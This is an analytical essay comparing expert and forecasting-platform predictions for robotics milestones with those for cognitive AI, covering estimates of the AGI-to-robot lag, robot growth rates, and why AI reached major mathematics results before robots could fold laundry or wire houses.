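Forecasters on Metaculus list 14 factors behind the 74%. Four concern learning, and another four concern prices and production. The learning factors include Physical Intelligence's post of 16 April 2026, "A Steerable Model with Emergent Capabilities". Its inclusion is the most direct evidence that a particular robot model influenced a forecast. The list is a rough guide at best, since it includes delays from unreliable actuators as a reason for a higher probability.

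Price probably explains less of the rise than its place on the list suggests. The Chinese company Unitree began selling its G1 humanoid for about $16,000 in 2024, so forecasters in autumn 2025 already knew that a humanoid could cost less than the price limit. Cheap robots may explain why the forecast was as high as 42%, but something newer must have raised it to 74%. Better learning is a good candidate, and a looser reading of the resolution criteria is another.

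A change in who was forecasting could also explain much of the shift. A median of 74% among 112 people means that about 56 of them gave a forecast of 74% or higher. If all 42 newcomers did, only 14 of the original 70 forecasters had to. Recent forecasts also get extra weight, which increases the newcomers' influence. People who join a robotics question in 2026 may well do so because they are excited about robots.

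The surveys had a similar problem because the 2023 sample added four venues, but Grace and colleagues could check the effect. Forecasts from respondents at the new venues differed from the original group's by about three weeks for laundry, a month for running and less than three months for LEGO. The larger sample therefore doesn't explain why the laundry and LEGO forecasts didn't move earlier.

The question format could also distort the comparison. Adamczewski points out that respondents who give probabilities for fixed horizons are judging different calendar years in each survey. "Within ten years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next, so someone who answered 50% both times moved their forecast a year later, perhaps without noticing. The task-by-task comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the respondents who gave years.

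General excitement about AI is harder to separate from the effect of VLAs. Grace and colleagues note that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasters who change their estimates that much will probably expect robots sooner as well, even if they haven't heard of π0. The 2023 survey could separate the two influences because it covered both writing and robots. Separating them on the platforms would require comparing each robot question with a software question over the same weeks.

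VLAs may have caused some of the investment in robotics. If investors funded robot companies because of π0, and forecasters then changed their forecasts because of the funding, π0 affected the forecasts indirectly. Controlling for investment would therefore hide part of the effect of VLAs. Chinese price cuts are easier to treat as a separate cause. In November 2023, nearly a year before π0, the Chinese government set a target of mass-producing humanoids by 2025, so robots would probably have become cheaper without VLAs.

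The best way to test whether new models changed people's forecasts is to follow the same people over time. In 2022, AI Impacts planned a matched panel in which everyone who had answered in 2016 or 2019 would get their old questions again. A new round of that panel would show whether individual researchers now expect laundry robots sooner. Metaculus could check how many forecasters who had answered the $20,000 question before 16 April 2026 raised their forecasts in the following fortnight. If most of the rise came from people who joined later, the new model probably contributed much less to it.

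## Estimates of the lag between cognitive AGI and capable robots

The lag is the time between cognitive AGI (AI that matches skilled people at nearly all work that needs no body) and robots able to do most physical work. Excitement about AI can shift forecasts of both without changing the lag. One can estimate the lag by subtracting one forecast from the other, asking people for it directly, or building a scenario or model of what happens after AGI. Estimates range from about a year to more than a decade, partly because some measure the time until the first capable robot and others the time until there are hundreds of millions of robots.

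### Two Metaculus questions about general AI

Metaculus has two questions about when someone will announce a general AI, and only the stricter one involves a robot. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, which Metaculus (2023) defines as "a single unified software system" that passes several tests. The tests differ in every area:

| | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
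| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU |
| Maths or programming | A better score than about 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks |
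| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with a robot, following instructions written for people |

One successful car is enough, so the strict question is about a first capable robot and not about large numbers.

In autumn 2025, the Metaculus page for the weak question (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of 17 October 2027 for weak AI and June 2033 for strict AI, a gap of 5 years and 8 months. A Metaculus page from 2026 showed medians of 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, a gap of 3 years and 2 months, with at least 1,800 forecasters on each question. The strict median has since moved to 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. If the weak median has not changed, the gap is now 2 years and 7 months.

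The difference has more than halved in about a year, almost entirely because the strict date moved earlier. Forecasters may not expect the robot any sooner, because the strict question resolves only when one system has passed every test, and the last to be passed could be the two-hour conversation. A Longterm Wiki summary from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models lists robotics and coding as the areas where AI was furthest from passing. Coding has improved greatly since then, so the robot is probably one of the last obstacles, but the medians can't show how much of the wait is due to it.

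Neither date fits the definition of the lag well, because both come too early. The weak question, which marks the start of the lag, sets a far lower standard than cognitive AGI, since leading models have been beating most students at school maths for years. The strict question marks the end, but assembling one model car is far easier than doing most physical work. The two errors partly cancel out, by an unknown amount.

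### Why subtracting medians misleads

Better questions would not fix the arithmetic. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Cognitive AGI | Capable robots | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| C | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |

The median lag between AGI and robots is two years, even though the median dates, 2032 for AGI and 2040 for robots, are eight years apart. The eight-year difference comes from combining the AGI date in future B with the robot date in future A, and no single future has a lag of eight years.

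Means don't have this problem. In the example, the mean dates are five years apart, and the mean lag is also five years. But a few very late answers can distort a mean, as they did in ESPAI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the rules of the strict Metaculus question, showed an expected year of 2036, about six years later than the Metaculus median. Very late answers may account for part of the difference.

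It is plausible that the lag would be long after an early AGI and short after a late one, as in the example. If AGI takes until 2050, robot makers have two more decades to improve their machines. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if AGI is built in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work.

The estimated lag depends heavily on which quartiles of the Metaculus forecasts one subtracts. In the 2026 readings, the lower quartiles of the weak and strict questions were 18 months apart, the medians 38 months and the upper quartiles almost seven years. These gaps would be the lags in fast, average and slow futures only if the futures with the earliest AGI also had the earliest robots, which isn't true in the example.

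Combining forecasts from different groups can give a meaningless estimate of the lag. For example, the LEAP experts' median for cognitive AGI was 2050 and the Metaculus median for a household robot was 2032, which would make the lag minus 18 years. The gap between ESPAI's dates for all tasks and all jobs is also a poor estimate, since it mostly reflects how people understood the questions.

Forecasts from one person at least reflect a single view of the future. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research published several in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. According to the summary *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, his median is mid-2032 for AI that outdoes the top experts and late 2034 for "AI stack + conflict parity". Parity means that losing all the people would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. The "stack" is presumably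 the chain of mines, chip plants and power stations that AI depends on, so parity would require many robots.

Greenblatt's two medians are about two and a half years apart, but he gives the milestones almost the same chance of being reached by the end of 2028 (19% for expert-beating AI and 17% for parity). He may expect the lag to be very short if AI advances quickly, which is the opposite of the pattern in the example. Or he may think parity sometimes comes first, because people could still be very useful in the stack after AI has reached parity.

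### Asking people for the lag

A platform can ask forecasters for the lag directly instead of subtracting one forecast date from another. Metaculus does this for a different pair of events, the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 8.45 to 117 months. A similar question about robots would be more useful if it asked for separate answers depending on whether cognitive AGI arrives before 2030, in the 2030s or later.

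Other Metaculus questions offer indirect evidence about robots. On one, 28 forecasters expect 39.7% of the American population to have jobs five years after AGI, down from about 60% today, a loss of roughly a third of jobs. On another, 35 forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year at that point. These changes are big, but they seem too small for a world in which robots already do most physical work and AI does the rest. The forecasters probably expect robots to take more than five years to arrive in large numbers, although they may also think that laws or customers' preferences will keep people in work.

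The blog Second Thoughts estimated that very capable robots will arrive no more than a few years after AI can do the bulk of mental work. The estimate covers when such robots will exist, not how many there will be. A reader asked how plausible this was, given that more than a quarter of American GDP comes from industries that depend on physical labour. The blog replied that the estimate was an intuition, based partly on how well the methods behind language models were working in robots. It is therefore an informed guess, with no calculation to support it.

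In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a much more demanding milestone, "self-sufficient AI", which would have enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives.

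These figures count from today instead of from AGI, but they still limit how long the lag could be. Self-sufficient AI would need both cognitive AGI and large numbers of robots, so if it arrives within ten years, the lag between the two must be less than ten years. Cotra's forecast therefore implies a more than 50% chance of a lag that short. The lag could be much shorter, because she expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel.

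Lee also imagines a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would be technically possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

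### AI 2027 and its updates

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the shortest lag. In its main ending, an AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task in December 2027. The AI then directs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses to build factories in special economic zones, where governments have waived most regulations. By the end of 2028, these factories produce a million new robots a month. By late 2029, most people are only pretending to do their jobs. The lag is about one year to mass production and two years to robots doing most work, plus a few months if cognitive AGI came earlier in 2027.

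The first of those years depends on how fast factories can switch to making robots. The scenario draws on the Second World War, when car factories began making tanks and planes, but assumes that a million superintelligences could do in one year what would take about five at wartime speed. Its writers call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. Denain and Rivière, who assume ordinary human managers, think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable three years after a surge in demand. The scenario has 12 million robots a year, of various kinds, after one year.

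AI 2027 also compares the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant can produce 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. A robot economy might therefore be able to reproduce itself in under a year. But the plant doesn't make the presses and welding robots it uses, and it buys many parts from suppliers, so its output by weight is weak evidence of how quickly it could build another factory.

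The scenario's writers have since updated their dates for software, but those updates don't date the robots:

- In December 2025, AI Futures (2025), the group behind the scenario, released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one.
- In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
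- AI Futures shortened its timelines slightly in its next update.
- An update in November 2026, which Metaculus lists among the factors affecting its AGI forecast, has a title saying that the "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The updates still allow a rough estimate of the robot date. In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month 21 months after AI takes over coding in March 2027. Adding 21 months to Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median gives spring 2030. This is probably too early, because the writers say that later coding automation would also mean slower progress afterwards. If the November title reflects a return to the original coding date, the original robot date of late 2028 would apply.

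### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives a growth rate rather than a date. Its central estimate, which Forethought reached in two ways, is that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

The first method is to calculate how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. American manufacturing has about twice as much capital as the value it adds in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought thinks AI managers could make factories two to four times faster, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

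The second is to estimate how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because building new factories quickly would cost far more than using existing ones. It then shortens the estimate to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

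Both calculations assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies, so they count from the first capable robot and leave out the time it takes to build one. Forethought expects physical work to be automated after mental work, but doesn't say how many years later.

The doubling time can be turned into an estimate of how long it would take to get robots in large numbers. Going from 100,000 capable robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings. Forethought also expects robots to get cheaper as companies make more of them, so that the growth rate itself doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time is:

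| The growth rate doubles after | Time from 100,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| Every doubling in the number of robots | 2 years |
| Every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| Every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| Never | 10 years |

The figure of three doublings applies to the economy as a whole. The figure of 5.4 years is about half the low end of Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. If Forethought's doubling time stayed at one year instead of shrinking, the result would be ten years, which is within Lee's range. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether robots will make robot production faster and faster.

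*The AI industrial explosion, part 5* estimates that a shortage of robots would slow growth by several years after AGI, but that not knowing which robots to build would add little to that delay. It estimates that more than half of the tasks in the jobs needed to run a self-reproducing industrial economy are unnecessary or could be done remotely, while 33% require movement and dexterity. About half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the building around the machines. Engineers could also test and improve imperfect robots while production was already growing.

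The essay's estimate applies only to heavy industry. It excludes waiters, babysitters and carers because an economy could multiply its robots without them, so it is little help in predicting when robots could do tasks such as changing a nappy. The writer acknowledges not having graded the construction tasks one by one, and guesses that a few percent of the work is beyond today's technology. The hardest tasks include routing floppy cables and connecting hidden parts by touch.

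### AI doing the robotics research

The main argument for a short lag is that AI could do the research needed for better robots. How much this would help depends on how much of the research time goes on thinking rather than physical tests. Suppose capable robots need ten more years of work at today's pace, and AI does the thinking 20 times faster but can't speed up the tests. If thinking takes 70% of the time, the remaining work takes 10 × (0.7/20 + 0.3), or about 3.4 years. If it takes only 30%, the work takes about 7.2 years. These shares are invented, but they show that most of the wait could remain even if AI made the thinking extremely fast.

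Better simulations would move some testing into software. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* argues that poor simulated physics is holding back training for many manipulation tasks, and that AI could help fix this well before AGI, since the work is mostly programming and physics. Large fleets of robots would also help, because a grasp lasts only a second or two and a thousand robot arms could practise a very large number of grasps in a day. Durability is harder to test quickly. Engineers can run a robot finger day and night to imitate years of wear, but they may miss faults that develop slowly.

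### Putting an AGI in charge of a robot

According to a second argument, the lag between cognitive AGI and the first capable robot could be almost zero. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* argues that an AI able to do all remote work would need spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to learn on the job. A person with those skills learns to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. An AGI should be able to learn to operate a robot just as quickly, and could then copy what it had learned to every other robot.

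This would also make the shortage of physical data less important. According to the essay, people need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines. One robot practising around the clock would reach 5,000 hours in seven months, and 100 robots that pooled their experience would do so in about two days. The data shortage therefore lengthens the lag only if cognitive AGI learns physical skills as inefficiently as today's robot models, which need far more examples than a person does.

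Teleoperation is a rough test of the argument because it puts a human mind in control of a robot body. Under human control, 1X's NEO could do household chores, but only slowly and unsteadily. The essay argues that such tests show only the minimum a robot body can do, because operators have to work through clumsy headsets. That is fair, but an AGI would also have to work with NEO's weak sense of touch and poor balance. On this evidence, cognitive AGI could produce a slow household robot almost immediately, but a robot electrician would also need a better body.

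### Repairs and the last 1% of the work

Lee argues for a long lag mostly because he expects robots to spread slowly after the first capable one is built. When he visited the delivery company Starship, its simple wheeled robots seemed to work so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. He thinks maintenance, reliability and thin profits held them back. A humanoid has far more parts that can fail, and no employer will want one whose elbow motor wears out every week, however clever it is.

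Better AI would help with some of this, for example by designing a stronger motor, but it couldn't quickly prove that the motor lasts for years. This is a good reason to expect extra years between a prototype and mass use, but a weaker reason to expect the prototype itself to be late. Lee also accepts that quantity can partly make up for quality. Cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

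Missing know-how could delay mass production too. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Robots need chips, so an AI without that experience would face the same problem. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because the work is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her answer is stronger if the industry's workers are still there to teach the AI, as they would be barring a catastrophe.

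Cotra and Lee may disagree less about when robots will be able to do most physical work than their dates for self-sufficient AI suggest. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, while people carry parts to them, repair them and unload the trucks. His example is a mine in Chile that still needs someone on site for the 1% of the work its robots can't do. The need for that person could delay self-sufficient AI by decades, but would barely change when robots can do most physical work.

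## Forecast order and actual order: physical against cognitive milestones

The AI researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 expected that robots could wire a house before AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median forecasts were 2040 for wiring a new home, 2045 for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal and 2050 for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and helped to solve another in November, but it is very unlikely that any robot has wired a house.

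### The mathematics of 2026

According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

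The 2023 median for such a problem was therefore about 24 years too late. The December 2024 wave was even further off, with a median of about 2054 according to Todd, although the first solution came less than two years after that survey. LEAP's experts came closer in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That standard was easier to meet because help from AI was enough. Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

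The Riemann proof doesn't meet ESPAI's requirement that the AI solve a problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But other solutions could meet the requirement. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and the blogger thezvi reported that OpenAI had mostly given its model a single prompt per problem.

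The task about publishable theorems is stricter in one way, because the AI must also think of the theorems. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. People had posed those questions, so the results don't show that AI can choose worthwhile theorems. Some readers also doubted that AI could explain its research well enough to write the paper. That doubt matters less for the theorem task than for another ESPAI task, writing a high-quality machine-learning paper from scratch, which had a median forecast of 19 years.

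### Where the physical tasks stand

The 2016 dates in this table are median answers from respondents who supplied years. The 2023 dates are the survey's combined forecasts.

| Task | 2016 date | 2023 date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | By 2033 | Met, judging by a longer race |
| Fold laundry like shop staff | 2022 | By 2033 | Not met, mainly because robots are too slow |
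| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | By 2033 | Almost certainly not met |
| Wire a new home | Not asked | 2040 | Almost certainly not met |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Met, except perhaps for choosing the theorems |
| Solve a famous open problem | Not asked | 2050 | Met |

In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The human record was 57 minutes 20 seconds. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than the roughly 13 minutes the best men take in a 5 km race, over four times the distance. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) describes it as self-navigating. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes 19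 seconds under remote control, but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*.

ESPAI describes a 5 km race rather than a half-marathon, but it counts a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, and Honor's robot had already run faster than the task requires. The 2025 winner was much slower, taking 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, or about 38 minutes per 5 km, according to Yicai's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026). Respondents in 2016 thought running was the hardest of the three physical tasks, but robots managed it first.

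Laundry was supposed to be the easiest chore. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' improved model folds a shirt about every 90 seconds. Even on napkins, which are much simpler, DYNA's robot worked at about 60% of human speed. Sunday's Memo is more reliable on varied clothing but takes over two minutes per garment. None of these robots is as fast as shop staff, although a well-funded lab might close the gap on simple items within a year. Laundry is also one of the chores robots do best. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding in Stanford's latest AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

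The LEGO milestone is very unlikely to be met because it covers "any" set. In 1X's July video, NEO built LEGO structures with some help from engineers, but that is far from being able to build every set on sale. Furniture assembly is a similar problem with bigger parts, and Rivière and Denain put it in their lowest category, early research.

The best evidence on robots' ability to do electrical wiring comes from smaller jobs with cables. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted Rivière and Denain's test of connecting three types of cable inside a desktop computer. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, but these robots repeat the same job in a factory. Construction robots mostly do single steps such as bricklaying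 or demolition. A robot electrician would have to combine many steps in a building it had never seen, so one is extremely unlikely to have appeared by December.

### The 2016 forecasts, scored in 2023

In February 2023, a researcher went through the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The respondents' forecasts implied about nine. Sorting the verdicts by type gives this:

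| Type of task | Number | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 3 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0 |
| Playing games | 7 | 1 |
| Language, code, images and music | 19 | 9 |

The absence of all three physical tasks from the 10 is weak evidence that robots were behind. A random selection of 10 of the 32 tasks would have a 31% chance of including none of the three (22/32 × 21/31 × 20/30). The 10 also included no mathematics or physics tasks, so these results gave readers in 2023 no reason to expect AI to prove great theorems before robots could fold shirts.

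The scoring also shows that the forecasts for physical tasks were fairly good at that point. The researcher used the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21 overall. The method treats laundry as a 50% forecast and the other two physical tasks as 10% forecasts, so the three average (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.09, compared with about 0.23 for the other 29 tasks.

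Most of the penalty came from six cognitive tasks, such as transcribing speech in a noisy place and writing simple Python programs. These counted as 10% forecasts, and AI had done all six. The method exaggerates the errors somewhat because it rounds probabilities down. A task given a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10 still counts as 10% after five and a half years. Even so, the respondents' biggest mistakes were clearly about software that arrived earlier than they expected.

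Several of the verdicts are open to dispute, all of them about cognitive tasks:

- One critic argued that sorting long lists and writing Python shouldn't count, because the survey described particular conditions for learning them. He later gave way on sorting.
- The researcher first counted the video game StarCraft II as met, then reversed this because the AI had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best.
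- Explaining a game's moves changed in the other direction, after readers pointed to ChatGPT's commentary on chess.
- Some readers thought AI could already translate as well as an untrained bilingual person and write a good school essay. The researcher disagreed on translation, but accepted that a chatbot released around then could write the essay.

Nobody in the discussion argued that a robot had met any of the physical milestones. The researcher thought that if labs had made a serious attempt a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance they would have achieved two of these four tasks: laundry, Angry Birds, an Atari task and a version of Go with limited practice.

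### Whether people underestimate robots too

Most of the forecasters Todd scored in October 2026 had underestimated AI, some by a wide margin. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could by April. Only company leaders were too optimistic. What they promised within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

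Forecasts about robots don't consistently share these errors, which were about software and money. The 2016 date for laundry was too early. The 2016 median for running was almost exactly right, and the 2022 median of 2032 was six years too late. Benjie Holson, who designed the 15 household challenges, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Company leaders have been too optimistic about both robots and software, and several of Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped by a year or more.

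Physical versus cognitive may not be the best way to divide the tasks. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions about AI, none of which required a robot. By August, AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, with a perfect score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but only about on track in logistics. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

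Planning a wedding requires no physical work, but it depends on florists, guests and changes of plan, and no program can check the result. Some of the gap between mathematics and robotics probably exists because mathematical tasks are well defined and robotic tasks are messy. The writer acknowledges choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

### Why mathematics came first

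Automatic checking explains the most. It takes a computer little work to check whether a proof in Lean is valid. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that translating OpenAI's 166-page paper into checkable form by hand would take 132,800 hours, based on 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times that for a page of research. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. An AI that can check its own arguments this fast can try a huge number of them and discard the bad ones.

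A robot practising folding needs a real shirt or a good simulation of one, and someone has to crumple it again after each attempt. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists the cost of hardware and the work of resetting the scene, neither of which exists for a language test. It also describes volunteers who signed up to compare robot models but often didn't finish. Running fits this explanation well, because judging it takes only a clock and a finish line.

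Games fit this pattern less well, because AI had met only one of the seven game tasks by February 2023 even though games are scored automatically. Automatic scoring helps only when someone works on the task, and AI likely failed at Angry Birds, which seems ideal for trial and error, because no leading lab was seriously trying.

Effort and money probably explain some of the difference for wiring and LEGO, which have attracted less commercial interest than laundry. They explain little about laundry, since several companies are competing to sell a folding robot. Mathematics benefits from money that companies spend for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd. Improving a model for programmers may also make it better at proofs, but not necessarily at controlling a gripper. Anthropic found that general models handle objects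 far worse when they control a robot arm directly than when they work through a VLA.

That result also supports the explanation that robots lack training data, since a person has to teleoperate a robot through a new task hundreds of times. The shortage is less severe for a single chore than for chores in general. Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's challenges, but nobody has shown that nine hours per task would be enough for a robot that must handle any shirt, lock or kitchen.

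The wording also makes the mathematics task easier to meet. An AI has to solve only one problem from a list, whereas a robot has to be able to build any LEGO set. If the mathematics task had required solving every problem on the list, AI would not have met it, because P versus NP is still open. If the laundry task had required only neat T-shirts at any speed, Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate would have met it by February 2026. That would still have been about four years after the 2016 median, so strict wording explains only part of the delay. No reasonable change to the wording would put wiring before the mathematics of 2026.

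### How much the order can show

The reversal should not have been very surprising to someone who held the survey's median views. Suppose that wiring and the famous mathematics problem each had a constant chance per year of being achieved, with medians of 17 and 27 years, and that neither affected the other. The chance of the mathematics coming first would be 17 / (17 + 27), or 39%. The date is much stronger evidence against the forecast, because on the same assumptions the chance of solving the problem within three years was 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%.

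The results for different tasks are also not all independent. Both mathematical milestones relied on similar models and the same kind of proof checker, so they nearly count as one success. Similarly, a much better robot hand could help robots achieve the laundry, LEGO and wiring tasks sooner. Running is the only physical task that robots have clearly achieved, and it provides almost no evidence about how soon they will master tasks that need hands.

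The order changed mainly because AI reached the mathematics milestones earlier than forecast. Among the physical tasks, laundry and LEGO are late by the 2016 forecasts, but the 2023 forecasts put both at 2033. The median forecast for a robot first wiring a house is 2040.
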